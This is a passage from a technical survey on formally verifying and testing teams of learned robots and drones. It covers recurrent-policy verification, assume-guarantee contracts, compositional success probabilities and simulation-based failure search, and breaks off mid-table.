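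A proof about the trees would apply to the networks only if the trees over-approximated them. For each leaf of a tree, a network verifier would have to show that the network always takes the tree's action in the situations that reach that leaf. Wherever this failed, the model would have to allow the network's other possible actions. The drones' policies are also recurrent, so their actions may depend on memory that the trees don't receive.

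### Teams with memory

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti analyse recurrent networks directly in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025). The system's state consists of the environment and every agent's memory. Their tool first passes linear bounds through the time steps, which is fast but over-approximates. If the bounds don't settle whether the property holds, the tool solves an exact mixed-integer program.

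For a single agent, the tool can sometimes prove a property for all time by finding a set of states that the system never leaves, as in the landing loop. In one task, an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. The tool proved within 12 seconds that a policy with two layers of 16 memory units keeps the pole balanced forever. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, two of the four checks timed out after almost three hours. Both policies have 32 units in total, so the amount of memory is a poor guide to how hard a policy is to verify.

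In the team experiments, two or four agents had to spread out to cover the same number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent had two layers of eight memory units. The researchers checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one. They looked ahead at most nine steps in each part of the formula, and the computing time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

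The paper reports that one property held and the other failed, but its formulas seem to be swapped. As printed, they imply that the agent would stay at a landmark without returning to one, which is impossible. The paper's description in words implies that the agent keeps returning but doesn't stay. Neither property covers collisions or the other agents' success, so even if both held, most of the team's task would remain unverified.

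### Estimating failures from sampled memories

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) estimate how often a policy would choose an undesired action in a given situation, such as moving towards an obstacle. The difficulty is that most random lists of numbers could never occur as the agent's memory. Their method, RNN-ProVe, works as follows:

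1. Record the agent's situations and memories during training, and train a classifier to recognise which memories can occur in each situation.
2. Draw random memories for the situation of interest and keep those that the classifier accepts.
3. Run the policy with each accepted memory and count how often it chooses the undesired action.

The error bound combines the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that measurement and the sampling error. To keep the sampling error within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the method needs

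$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

accepted memories. An error of 2 percentage points with 99.95 percent confidence requires about 10,400. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many, so the method is poorly suited to very rare failures.

The table shows the results from a million random memories. The stated error bounds hold with 99 percent confidence.

| Task | Memory units per agent | Undesired actions | Error bound (percentage points) | Slower comparison method |
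|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.42% | 1.0 | 1.44% in 223 s |
| One agent, 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.37% | 1.05 | 13.01% in 1,051 s |
| One agent, 16 × 16 grid | 12 | 0.79% | 2.61 | Unfinished after 45 minutes |
| Two agents push a box, 10 × 10 grid | 16 | 1.18% | 1.76 | Not applicable |
| Two agents push a box, 20 × 20 grid | 32 | 1.73% | 2.12 | Not applicable |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds for each result, not counting training. Without the classifier, the estimate for the smallest grid rose to 24 percent, because most of the sampled memories were impossible.

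In the last three rows, the error bound is larger than the estimate, so the true figure could be zero or more than twice the estimate. The bound may also be too narrow, because it adds the classifier's error rate directly, while the percentages refer only to accepted memories. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier had an error rate of 1.64 percent and accepted about 12.7 percent of the random memories. If all its errors were wrong acceptances, they would make up about 13 percent of the accepted memories. The comparison method provided an independent check of the classifier only on the smallest grid, where the results agreed well.

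The method gives every possible memory equal weight, however often it occurs in missions, so the percentages are not mission failure rates.

An agent's behavior is "undesired" here if it doesn't push when in front of the box. The box moves only if both agents push, but RNN-ProVe checks each agent separately and reports the worse result. If each failed to push in 1.7 percent of cases, at least one could fail in up to 3.4 percent. The check also doesn't show that the agents reach the box at the same time.

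### Unfamiliar and hostile partners

The methods that learn from recorded behaviour depend on the original partners. RNN-ProVe's classifier learns from memories that arose in training. A new partner may produce different memories, which the classifier could reject as impossible and leave out of the count. Farooq and Iqbal's model also relies on the recorded behaviour of the same team. So if engineers retrain one of five drones, they should recheck all ten pairs, including the six that don't contain the retrained drone.

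The aircraft experiment comes closest to testing a change of partner, because the other aircraft manoeuvred, whereas the group's earlier checks had included only level traffic. But both aircraft used the same networks, so the experiment doesn't show how VerticalCAS would work with another manufacturer's system.

Engineers can measure how much team members depend on their usual partners by training several teams separately and then exchanging their members. Five teams, each with one drone and one ground robot, give five familiar pairings and 20 unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar pairings performed much worse, that would mean the members had learned habits specific to their own teams.

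Strategic properties offer some protection against a hostile partner, because they must hold whatever the partner does within its rules. In the aircraft experiment, the property doesn't cover a second pilot who ignores the rules. To cover that case, the model would have to allow all 11 accelerations at every step, which would raise the number of combinations over three seconds from 64 to 10,648. Three seconds was already the limit for two of the starting positions.

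The environment in Hosseini and colleagues' model can have several possible next states, so a verifier could instead treat an untrusted member as part of the environment and let it do anything physically possible, as in the unrestricted model of a person. If a hostile ground robot can park on the only landing pad, no training can guarantee that the drone will land there safely, so the team needs a second landing place.

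### Copies of one policy and teams with different roles

In all these experiments, the team members have the same role. Farooq and Iqbal's drones are identical, and the two aircraft are nearly identical, with networks that receive the same information from opposite points of view. The agents that cover landmarks have the same observations, actions and network size, and the two box-pushing agents have the same task.

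Kouvaros describes methods for teams with different roles or faulty members, but only for agents with written rules. In 2023 he listed teams of any number of neural-symbolic agents as future work. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell then introduced a model of such teams, with the number of agents as a parameter, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024).

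The definition of a neural interpreted system allows different roles, because each agent can have its own networks, private state and actions. The original rescue team would fit, with a network for the drone's detector and written rules for all the decisions. The aircraft experiment doesn't show how long checking this team would take. But in the harder aircraft cases the tool could check only three steps ahead, and the run that leaves the drone stranded over the occupied pad lasts four steps from the moment the drone turns back.

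## Deriving a team guarantee from guarantees for its members

Checking a team as one system soon takes too much computation, especially when its members contain neural networks. Engineers can instead verify each member separately and logically derive the team's guarantee from the individual results. This works only if each result states the assumptions about the other members that it depends on.

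### Contracts

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ is the set of behaviours that a member may assume and $G$ is the set that it must guarantee. A behaviour here is a full record, over time, of everything the members share, such as the pad and the radio messages. A member satisfies the contract if each of its behaviours in $A$ is also in $G$. The standard account of the theory is the monograph *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018).

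The repaired pad design, in which the drone warns the ground robot by radio, needs three contracts (all numbers for the rescue team are illustrative):

| Contract | May assume | Must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, warning | Nothing | Sends a warning as it turns back with 4 units |
| Drone, landing | The pad is free within 4 steps of turning back and stays free; the wind wastes at most one step | Lands before its battery is empty |
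| Ground robot | Nothing | Is off the pad within 2 steps of receiving a warning, and stays off until the drone has left again |

A contract requires nothing when its assumption is false. A member that can make the assumption false can therefore satisfy the contract without doing anything useful. For example, if a drone's contract assumes that the pad is clear, the drone can satisfy it by dropping equipment on the pad. Assumptions should concern only things that the member doesn't control.

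It makes no difference to a contract if we replace $G$ by "$G$, or not $A$". *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) uses this form, called saturated, to define refinement and composition. A contract $(A_2, G_2)$ refines $(A_1, G_1)$ if

$$A_2 \supseteq A_1 \quad\text{and}\quad G_2 \subseteq G_1,$$

so it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Any member that satisfies the refined contract also satisfies the original. A new ground robot that always clears the pad in one step can replace the old one without a new proof for the drone. A robot that clears it in one step only on dry ground can't, because its contract adds an assumption.

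The composition of two contracts is the strongest contract that the pair is sure to satisfy when each member satisfies its own:

$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \overline{(G_1 \cap G_2)},$$

where the bar means "not". The expression for $A$ looks odd, but its effect is simple. The surroundings need to supply only those assumptions that the members don't supply to each other. Here the robot's guarantee makes the drone's assumption about the pad true, provided that the radio delivers each warning within one step. The team's contract still contains the assumptions about the radio and the wind, and someone has to check those in the field.

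### A proof rule that avoids the joint model

Verifiers write $\langle A\rangle M \langle P\rangle$ for the claim that whenever $M$ is part of a system that satisfies $A$, the system also satisfies $P$. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes the simplest rule for two members and a safety property:

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle M_1 \langle P\rangle \qquad \langle \mathit{true}\rangle M_2 \langle A\rangle}{\langle \mathit{true}\rangle\, M_1 \,\|\, M_2\, \langle P\rangle}$$

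If the drone is safe whenever the pad is free in time, and the robot always frees it in time, they are safe together. To see why the rule is sound, suppose the pair had an unsafe run. The robot always satisfies $A$, so its part of that run would too. The drone would then have an unsafe run under $A$, which contradicts the first premise.

Neither premise involves both members' full models. Suppose the assumption is an automaton with six states: one before the warning, four for a pad still occupied after zero to three steps, and one for a free pad. Without wind and radio delay, the first check covers at most 132 × 6 = 792 states and the second 24 × 6 = 144, while the joint model has up to 132 × 24 = 3,168. The reduction grows quickly with the size of the team. Ten members with 100 states each have up to $10^{20}$ joint states, but ten separate checks, each with a six-state assumption and a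 six-state guarantee, cover at most 36,000.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that the rule is also complete for communicating programs, meaning that a suitable assumption exists whenever the pair is safe. The proof uses $M_2$ itself as the assumption, which saves no work. The rule helps only if we can find an assumption much smaller than the member it replaces, and a team whose members constantly react to each other may not have one.

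For larger teams, *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (Dai, Benini and colleagues, 2017) uses a symmetric rule. Each member $M_i$ must satisfy $P$ under its own assumption $A_i$. A last check must show that any behaviour that breaks all the assumptions at once still satisfies $P$. Any team run that violated $P$ would have to break every $A_i$, since a member whose assumption held would prevent the violation, and the last check rules out such a run.

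The same division helps when the members are physically different. Hsieh verified a delivery application in which ground vehicles and quadrotors coordinate through shared variables. The proof covers the coordination program and assumes limits on how each vehicle moves. Hsieh then tested those limits for each type of vehicle with reachability analysis based on recorded or simulated motion. Replacing a quadrotor with another model requires new motion data but no new proof of the coordination. The conclusion that the vehicles never collide is only as certain as the evidence from this data, which is statistical.

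### When two guarantees depend on each other

In the original pad design, the robot eventually frees the pad if a report eventually comes, and the drone eventually reports if the pad is eventually free:

$$\Diamond\mathit{report} \rightarrow \Diamond\mathit{free}, \qquad \Diamond\mathit{free} \rightarrow \Diamond\mathit{report}.$$

Even though each member supplies what the other assumes, the two guarantees don't ensure that either event happens. If neither ever does, as in the deadlock over the pad, both formulas are true because their "if" parts are false. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) traces the problem to assumptions about an unlimited future, which can all fail together.

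Using the composition formula avoids this mistake. For these two contracts, it gives the team assumption $\Diamond\mathit{report} \vee \Diamond\mathit{free}$, so the guarantees are useful only if something outside the contracts causes one of these events.

Deadlines alone don't guarantee that anything happens. "The robot frees the pad within 2 steps of a report" and "the drone reports within 3 steps of the pad becoming free" are both true if the drone never reports and the pad never becomes free.

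Circular reasoning is sound for safety properties if the guarantees hold at the start and each member's guarantee for the next step depends only on what the others have done up to now. Suppose the drone and the robot share one electronic token, and each may use the pad only while holding it. Each guarantees to follow this rule at step $t+1$ provided that the other has followed it up to step $t$. Both follow it at step 0, so both follow it at step 1, then at step 2, and so on. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which presents a method for verifying computer networks, explicitly puts time into the assumptions so that every chain of dependencies leads back to the start instead of forming a circle.

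The one-step delay is essential. If each member had to obey at step $t$ only if the other obeyed at step $t$, both could break the rule at the same moment without violating their contracts. The rule must also be strong enough. Under the rule "Don't enter the pad if the other vehicle was on it one step ago", both vehicles could see a free pad and enter it together.

Liveness guarantees also need an order, and it must begin with something that happens unconditionally. In the repaired design, the drone sends its warning whatever the robot does. The robot then leaves, and the drone lands and delivers its report through the cable. Each event depends only on earlier ones. If the drone's warning contract had assumed a free pad, the dependencies would have been circular again. Proof rules exist for liveness guarantees that depend on each other in a circle, including one by Kenneth McMillan, but for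 a small team it is easier to redesign the messages to avoid the circle.

### Letting an algorithm find the assumption

Writing a good assumption by hand takes skill. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, automated the task with L\*, an algorithm that learns an unknown automaton by asking questions about it. For the drone and the robot, the procedure is as follows:

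1. L\* asks whether particular sequences of shared events are acceptable, such as "warning, one step, robot leaves". The tool runs the drone's model on each sequence and answers "no" if the drone can be stranded.
2. From the answers, L\* builds the smallest automaton that fits them. This is the proposed assumption.
3. The tool checks that the drone is safe under the assumption. If it isn't, the assumption allows a harmful sequence. L\* receives that sequence and proposes a new assumption.
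4. The tool checks that the robot satisfies the assumption. If it does, the proof is finished.
5. If the robot breaks the assumption, the tool runs the drone's model on the offending sequence. If the drone can be stranded, the team has a real fault. Otherwise the assumption was too strict, and L\* corrects it.

An early proposal might allow everything, and step 3 would reject it with a run in which the robot never leaves. The next might require the robot to leave at once. The robot, which needs three steps including the radio delay, would break that, but the drone can still land, so L\* would relax the requirement. If this continues, L\* arrives at the weakest assumption that keeps the drone safe, which is a free pad within four steps. It often stops earlier, because any assumption that passes both checks is enough. (The weakest assumption on a camera, derived earlier for a single aircraft,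 is the same idea applied to perception.)

Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) extended the method to start with only some of the events the members share and add others when needed, which can keep the assumption small. They report case studies in which the extended method scaled much better than checking the whole system. The method still needs someone to decide where to divide the system. Nam and Alur also automate that choice in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*.

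Dai and colleagues used modified versions of L\* to plan for a team of three real robots. One version learned a local mission for each robot, even without a complete model of the robot in advance. Another found the assumptions for the symmetric rule, and a third produced motion plans, which the robots revised when the surroundings differed from the map.

L\* needs a correct answer to every question, and these answers can be computed from a finite model. A neural policy that acts on camera images has no such model, and a few test runs can't establish that a sequence is always harmless. Learning assumptions is also difficult for probabilistic systems. *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012) reports that earlier attempts either relied on an incomplete rule or might never finish.

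### Multiplying probabilities of success

Often the most that engineers can say about a learned member is that it succeeds with a certain probability. Suppose a rescue has five subtasks in sequence: the drone photographs a sector, it reports a person, the coordinator sends the robot, the robot drives there, and the robot delivers a first-aid kit. If each succeeds with probability at least 0.98 from every permitted start, the whole sequence succeeds with probability at least

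$$0.98^5 \approx 0.904.$$

A team target of 0.99 requires each subtask to reach $0.99^{1/5} \approx 0.998$. The permitted failure rate for each subtask falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent.

The subtasks don't have to be independent, but every successful ending of one must be a permitted start for the next. If the first subtask succeeds, the second then begins from a permitted start and succeeds with probability at least 0.98, regardless of how the first one ended. The same applies to the other three. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this result that also covers plans with a choice of routes.

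They also use it in reverse, to divide an overall target among the subtasks. In their main experiment, a single simulated agent had to cross a labyrinth with probability at least 0.95, using a separate policy for each passage. An optimiser chose the shortest route, through rooms containing lava, and set a target of 0.97 for the policy that crossed the first of these rooms. Because a tenth of all moves went wrong at random, that policy reached only 0.88 before its training budget ran out. The optimiser then switched to a longer route without lava, and the policies trained for that route together exceeded 0.95. This took under two million training steps, compared with about 30 million for one policy trained on the whole labyrinth, although that policy wasn't given the list of passages.

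The product is valid only if each success rate holds from every permitted start. Suppose the ground robot always reaches its destination unless it starts facing a wall, which it does in 2 percent of tests. Its average success rate is then 98 percent. If the previous subtask always leaves it facing a wall, the team fails every time, even though the product of the five averages is 0.904.

Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, found this problem in practice. They trained a simulated racing car on five types of track segment and then joined the segments into tracks. A policy trained only to finish its own segment sometimes left the car close to a wall and pointing at it. In a second task, a robot moving through a series of rooms sometimes left through the left half of a doorway, which made the right-hand exit of the next room hard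 to reach.

Training the next policy to start from these awkward endings wasn't enough, because some of them remained difficult even with practice. Training each policy to finish in states that suited even the worst possible next subtask did work. A contract can require the same thing by narrowing the permitted endings, for example to those where the robot is at least a metre from any wall.

### Contracts for a mixed team that learns

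*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) extends the labyrinth method to teams whose members have different abilities. Its example, Chess-Maze, has a knight, a king and a rook that move as in chess. The pieces must hold down coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne.

The team's task is an automaton whose transitions are events, such as "someone presses the yellow plate". If the task needs the same event twice, the method treats the two occurrences as separate events. This matters in Chess-Maze. Early on, only the knight can reach the yellow plate, because it can jump over walls, but later the rook must press that plate while the knight holds the blue one.

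Klukas and Neary then split the task automatically. They give each event a small automaton with three states: *armed* (the event may be needed later), *active* (it can happen now) and *resolved* (it can no longer be needed). A member needs to follow only the events that change the status of its own events. They prove that these small automata, running together, reproduce the original task exactly, provided that the task automaton is deterministic and has a single end state that every other state can reach.

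A contract in this framework covers one or more events and has five parts:

- the events themselves;
- the automaton that tracks them;
- a time limit for each event;
- a required probability of success for each event;
- a rule for choosing which event the team attempts next.

A member's success probability for an event is its lowest probability, from any permitted start, of achieving that event within the time limit. If two members satisfy contracts for different events, and one can physically do its part alongside the other, the pair satisfies the composed contract.

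None of the contract's five parts mentions the member's body. Agents of different kinds can therefore replace each other, as long as the substitute meets the same time limit and probability. In the rescue team, a second drone could take over the delivery of a first-aid kit if it were reliable enough, and nobody would have to re-examine the other contracts.

The method doesn't require knowing in advance how well each agent handles each event. An optimiser assigns an agent to each event and sets success targets that meet the team's requirement with as little further training as possible. Up to ten of the policies that miss their targets then receive more training, the tool measures their success rates again, and the optimiser solves the problem again. The process ends when every policy meets its target, no assignment can meet the team's requirement, or the training budget runs out.

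In Chess-Maze, the optimiser first assigned the early yellow plate to the king, which reached it in 1 percent of trials. It later switched to a different route, where it reassigned two events to the knight and assigned the purple plate to the rook, which freed the knight for a further task. The six events listed in the final plan had estimated success rates between 0.98 and 1.00, with a product of about 0.96. The team completed the maze, but this result comes from one training run followed by one demonstration.

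The evidence is broader for three benchmarks, each with five training runs from different random seeds. The table also gives times from a separate, shorter experiment with three seeds. One comparison method trains every agent on the full task, another uses a fixed division of the task, and a third chooses among ten divisions.

| Benchmark | Team and task | Training time, contracts | Training time, other three methods |
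|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Buttons | Three agents hold buttons so that one can reach a goal | 1.1 s | 10.2–10.8 s |
| Four Buttons | Two agents press four buttons, yellow before red | 1.9 s | 14.1–15.7 s |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two cooks with different distances to walk make and deliver soup | 132 s | 1,369–1,447 s |

The contract-based teams succeeded in all 50 final tests for each seed, while the other methods were less consistent. In the kitchen, the pot also had a contract. The pot doesn't learn, but Klukas and Neary could calculate the probability that the soup would be ready in time, and the framework treats that probability like any other guarantee.

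The times differ by a factor of about seven to eleven, but contracts may account for only part of the difference. The new method stored its policies in tables, whereas the other three trained neural networks, which need much more computation per step. Klukas and Neary say that the experiment didn't separate these effects or measure how long each method took to reach a given success rate.

The comparison of success rates isn't quite even either. The other methods' step counts treated each agent's move as a separate step, so the same nominal budget gave them only a third or half as many moves of the whole team. Their policies also chose actions partly at random during evaluation, while the contract-based policies always took their highest-rated action. The results show that the contract-based method works on small grids, but they are weak evidence that it would beat the alternatives on equal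 terms.

### Applying the framework to the rescue team

The framework assumes that an idle agent doesn't interfere with the agents that are working. This is true in Chess-Maze, where pieces can share a square, but not in the rescue team. A ground robot idling on the pad prevents the drone from landing, and a drone idling in the air uses up its battery. Engineers could define idling to require that the robot be off the pad and the drone be on the ground, but they would then have to verify that each vehicle can always get into that state.

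It also assumes that the team attempts one event at a time. Photographing the sectors already fills the thirty minutes allowed for it, so if the robot could drive only while the drone was idle, every trip to a survivor would take extra time. More seriously, vehicles in the model can't collide or compete for the pad because they never move at the same time, so the proof leaves out the situations in which mixed teams are most likely to fail. Klukas and Neary list simultaneous events and idle agents that interfere as future work.

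The framework is also vulnerable to false reports. The agents assigned to an event announce whether they have succeeded, and the team moves on. If they wrongly report that a sector has been searched, for example, the mission can fail even if every later contract holds.

The largest gap between the theorem and the experiments is in the success rates. The theorem requires the lowest success probability over all permitted starts, but Klukas and Neary estimated each rate from 128 trials with randomly chosen starts, and they state that these estimates are not certified worst-case bounds. Suppose an event has 100 equally likely starts, and the policy always succeeds from 99 of them and always fails from the other. The lowest probability is then zero, but there is a 28 percent chance ($0.99^{128}$) that none of the 128 trials uses the bad start and the estimate is 1.00. A confidence bound doesn't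 solve this, because it limits the error in the average success rate, not in the worst case.

Replacing a team member makes the problem worse. The trials started from states that the original team could reach, and the new member may finish its subtask in different states. The success rate measured for the next subtask may then no longer apply, so engineers should measure it again even though the contract hasn't changed.

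For small grids with known probabilities of slipping, a probabilistic model checker could replace the 128 trials by calculating the exact success rate from every start. The product would then be a guarantee for the model. This approach would not work for the rescue drone, because its starts include every arrangement of light, smoke and rubble that its camera might see, and nobody can list those.

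## Testing teams in simulation and in the field

Where proof isn't possible, engineers have to run the team in a sample of conditions and count the failures. Testing has to carry the main claim in four situations:

- Engineers have no usable model of a component. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a black box if its workings are unknown, too complex to reason about, or hidden to protect a supplier's designs. A team with vehicles from several suppliers probably contains some.
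- The software is too large for provers or changes too often. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, consider formal verification of a complete, evolving drone system impractical for this reason.
- The result depends on physical contact, such as wheels slipping on loose bricks.
- People take part. A study of a robot handing table legs to a person, which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes, therefore combined proof with simulation and experiment.

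### From operating conditions to field trials

A test campaign for the rescue team has six steps:

1. Define the operating conditions. The engineers list the wind, light, smoke and radio losses for which the claim should hold, and estimate how often each occurs.
2. Generate scenarios. Each scenario fixes a map, the members' starting states, and the events that will happen and when. *RoboVAST* (2026) describes a system in which testers mark "variation points" in a scenario, and the software then generates and runs the variants.
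3. Choose coverage measures, which show what the scenarios have exercised, both for each member and for their interactions.
4. Run the scenarios and judge each one with an oracle, a rule that decides whether the team passed. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) names oracles and realistic environments as two things that are notoriously hard to design.
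5. Search for failures, starting from the runs that came closest to one.
6. Replay the failures on real vehicles, along with some ordinary scenarios.

Measuring coverage for each member separately can be misleading because it doesn't show which combinations of states have been tested. Suppose the drone can be flying out, searching or returning; the ground robot can be on the pad, driving or with a survivor; the coordinator either has a sector to assign or has none; and the radio can be working, delayed or silent. The team then has 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations of states.

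| What the tests must include | Smallest number of tests |
|---|---|
| Every condition of every member and of the radio | 3 |
| Every combination of two conditions | 9 |
| Every combination of three conditions | 27 |
| Every combination of all four | 54 |

The deadlock over the pad can occur only when the drone is returning while the robot is on the pad and the coordinator has no sector to assign. The three tests in the first row can fully cover every member and still miss the deadlock, and so can the nine tests in the second row. Timing adds more combinations, because a message that is harmless at one moment may be dangerous a second later.

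Chambers and colleagues show how much timing matters in their tests of Drone Response, a search-and-rescue platform that manages several drones. They used SaFUZZ, a fuzzer, which is a program that runs a system on many automatically varied inputs. They began with a hazard analysis and wrote three test specifications, which listed the flight modes, mission stages, disturbances, pilot commands and delays to combine. The oracle, a decision tree, classified each test as pass, fail or invalid. A test is invalid if, for example, the drone never reaches the situation the test was meant to examine.

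In one fault, the drone didn't always respond when the pilot tried to take manual control during take-off. The command failed in all 20 runs when the pilot sent it within the first second, and in 65 percent of runs when the pilot sent it between one and five seconds. After five seconds it always worked, so a single test eight seconds into the flight would have missed the fault. The autopilot starts a take-off in one flight mode and then switches to another, and the command worked only after the switch.

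Of 11,160 simulated tests, 77 failed. SaFUZZ grouped the failures into 11 cases, and the platform's lead architect confirmed eight of them as real faults, including one in the autopilot. The other three were false alarms caused by missing rules in the oracle. The developers had found only one of the eight faults in 18 months of ordinary development, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights.

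The tests covered the pilot, the mission software and the autopilot, but not how one drone affects another. For the rescue team, engineers would have to add specifications in which the event is a late report from the drone or a ground robot stopping on the pad.

### What a run of successes shows

Suppose the team succeeds with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent. All $n$ runs then succeed with probability $p^n$. For 95 percent confidence, we reject every value of $p$ that would make such a perfect record less than 5 percent likely. The lowest value left is the exact one-sided bound,

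$$p \geq 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 1,000 runs without a failure, this gives about 0.997, so the failure rate is at most about 0.3 percent. Hoeffding's inequality, a more general result, gives a much weaker bound:

$$p \geq 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.961.$$

Both bounds are valid, but Hoeffding's bound allows for 13 times as many failures. It applies to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the proportion of survivors found, and its margin is the same whether the observed average is 0.5 or 1. For a count of passes and failures, engineers should use the exact bound.

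The number of runs needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the total rises to about 4.7 million. At half an hour per mission, 3 million missions would take 171 years. Simulation is faster, but SaFUZZ took 248 hours to run its 11,160 tests. At that pace, 3 million tests would take more than seven years on the same computer.

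### Runs that count for less than they seem to

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that they test one fixed system under the conditions in which it will be used. Suppose the 1,000 runs use only 20 maps, with 50 runs on each, and the map alone determines whether the team succeeds. The engineers then have only 20 independent results, and the bound falls from 0.997 to $0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$.

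The total also has to exclude invalid runs. If the drone's battery ran low in only 600 of the runs, the other 400 did not test the battery rule, and the bound for that rule is 0.995.

A record of tests without failures applies only to the version of the software tested. By July 2025, developers had made 889 recorded changes to Drone Response since the version that Chambers and colleagues tested. Many may have been irrelevant to flight, but somebody would have to show that before reusing the results. In a mixed team, a change to any member means the whole team's record has to start again, unless engineers can show that the change doesn't matter.

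Repeated attempts make it more likely that a version passes by chance. A version with a true success rate of 0.997 has a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. If engineers test ten such versions, each with a minor change that doesn't help, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent. They should decide in advance how many attempts to allow, and require more failure-free runs if they allow more attempts.

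Finally, the scenarios may not resemble real missions. If 100 of the 1,000 runs took place at night, the bound for night missions is only 0.970. A rescue service that is mostly called out at night should use that figure.

### Searching for failures

When failures are rare, most random runs reveal nothing new. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods for finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

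Falsification is the search for a run that violates the specification. A robustness score, such as the one signal temporal logic defines, can guide the search. For the rescue drone, the score could be the time when the battery runs out minus the time when the drone can land. Suppose a random scenario scores 90 seconds. The tool slightly changes the wind, the radio delay and the robot's starting position, keeps the changes that lower the score, and repeats. A negative score means the tool has found a failure.

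This works best if the score changes gradually. Whether the detector missed a survivor is a yes-or-no result, so it doesn't show how close a scenario came to a miss, but the detector's confidence does. Searching separately for violations of each requirement is also better, because a combined score reflects only the smallest of the individual scores. If a drone usually passes 2 metres from the mast and lands with 90 seconds to spare, a tool using the combined score would concentrate on the mast and might never examine the pad. Manganaris and colleagues point out that even a long search that finds no violations doesn't guarantee that there are none.

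Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures. An algorithm, often a reinforcement learner, chooses disturbances at each step of a simulation. It is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for using improbable disturbances. The penalty matters because a drone that crashes when two ordinary gusts coincide is more urgent to fix than one that crashes only in a hurricane.

Sitorus and colleagues apply the method to a ship's collision-avoidance system. The learning algorithm trains an attacker that steers several other ships towards the ship being tested, and the reward discourages abrupt turns that real ships wouldn't make. Because the simulation joins sealed models from different suppliers, the attacker doesn't have access to their full internal states, so it uses a network with memory to make up for some of the missing information. They report that the trained attacker also works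 in other traffic situations and, after adjustment, against another version of the collision-avoidance system. How realistic the failures are depends on whether the reward captures how real ships move.

Disturbing one member of a team can harm another. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes a search for false position signals that indirectly cause collisions in a swarm. The search succeeded more often in larger swarms.

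### Estimating rare failures

Importance sampling makes a rare failure more common in simulation, then corrects the estimate for this change. For example, the drone that turns back at distance 3 with 4 units of battery is stranded if the wind wastes two or more of its next four steps. If the wind wastes each step independently with probability 0.001, this happens about six times in a million flights, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would probably contain no failures.

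Suppose the engineers raise the probability of a wasted step to 0.5 in the simulator. About 69 percent of the flights now fail. Each failed flight receives a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the simulator. For a flight with two wasted steps, the weight is

$$\frac{0.001^2 \times 0.999^2}{0.5^4} \approx 0.000016.$$

Adding up the weights of the failed flights and dividing by the total number of flights gives an estimate of the real failure rate. With 1,000 flights, the estimate is typically within about 4 percent of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million flights to be as precise.

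For a real team, nobody knows in advance which conditions to make more common. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict where failures occur. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a similar workflow as "find, target, certify".

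The weights are only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute them. If gusts cluster, so that a wasted step is followed by another half the time, the drone is stranded on about 1 flight in 670, which is 250 times the estimated rate. Running more simulations with the wrong wind model wouldn't reveal the error.

### A failure search on learned teams

In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) tested teams of two to six learned agents in four simulated environments. Each agent's network estimates the total reward the team will earn after each possible action. Since the agents share one reward, their highest estimates should be similar. If one agent's highest estimate is 100 and its partner's is 20, at least one estimate is probably wrong, and the agents may fail to cooperate.

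The researchers' method, DisQ, uses this gap to choose starting positions. It records the gaps in 25 trial episodes, then runs only the positions whose gap is larger than about 90 percent of the recorded gaps. Gross and colleagues combined DisQ with random testing and with a genetic algorithm, which creates new starting positions from the two that gave the lowest rewards. They allowed each method 1,000 positions and 25 repetitions. The table shows the numbers of failures and episodes run, and the failure rate, for three of the teams.

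| Team | Random | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|
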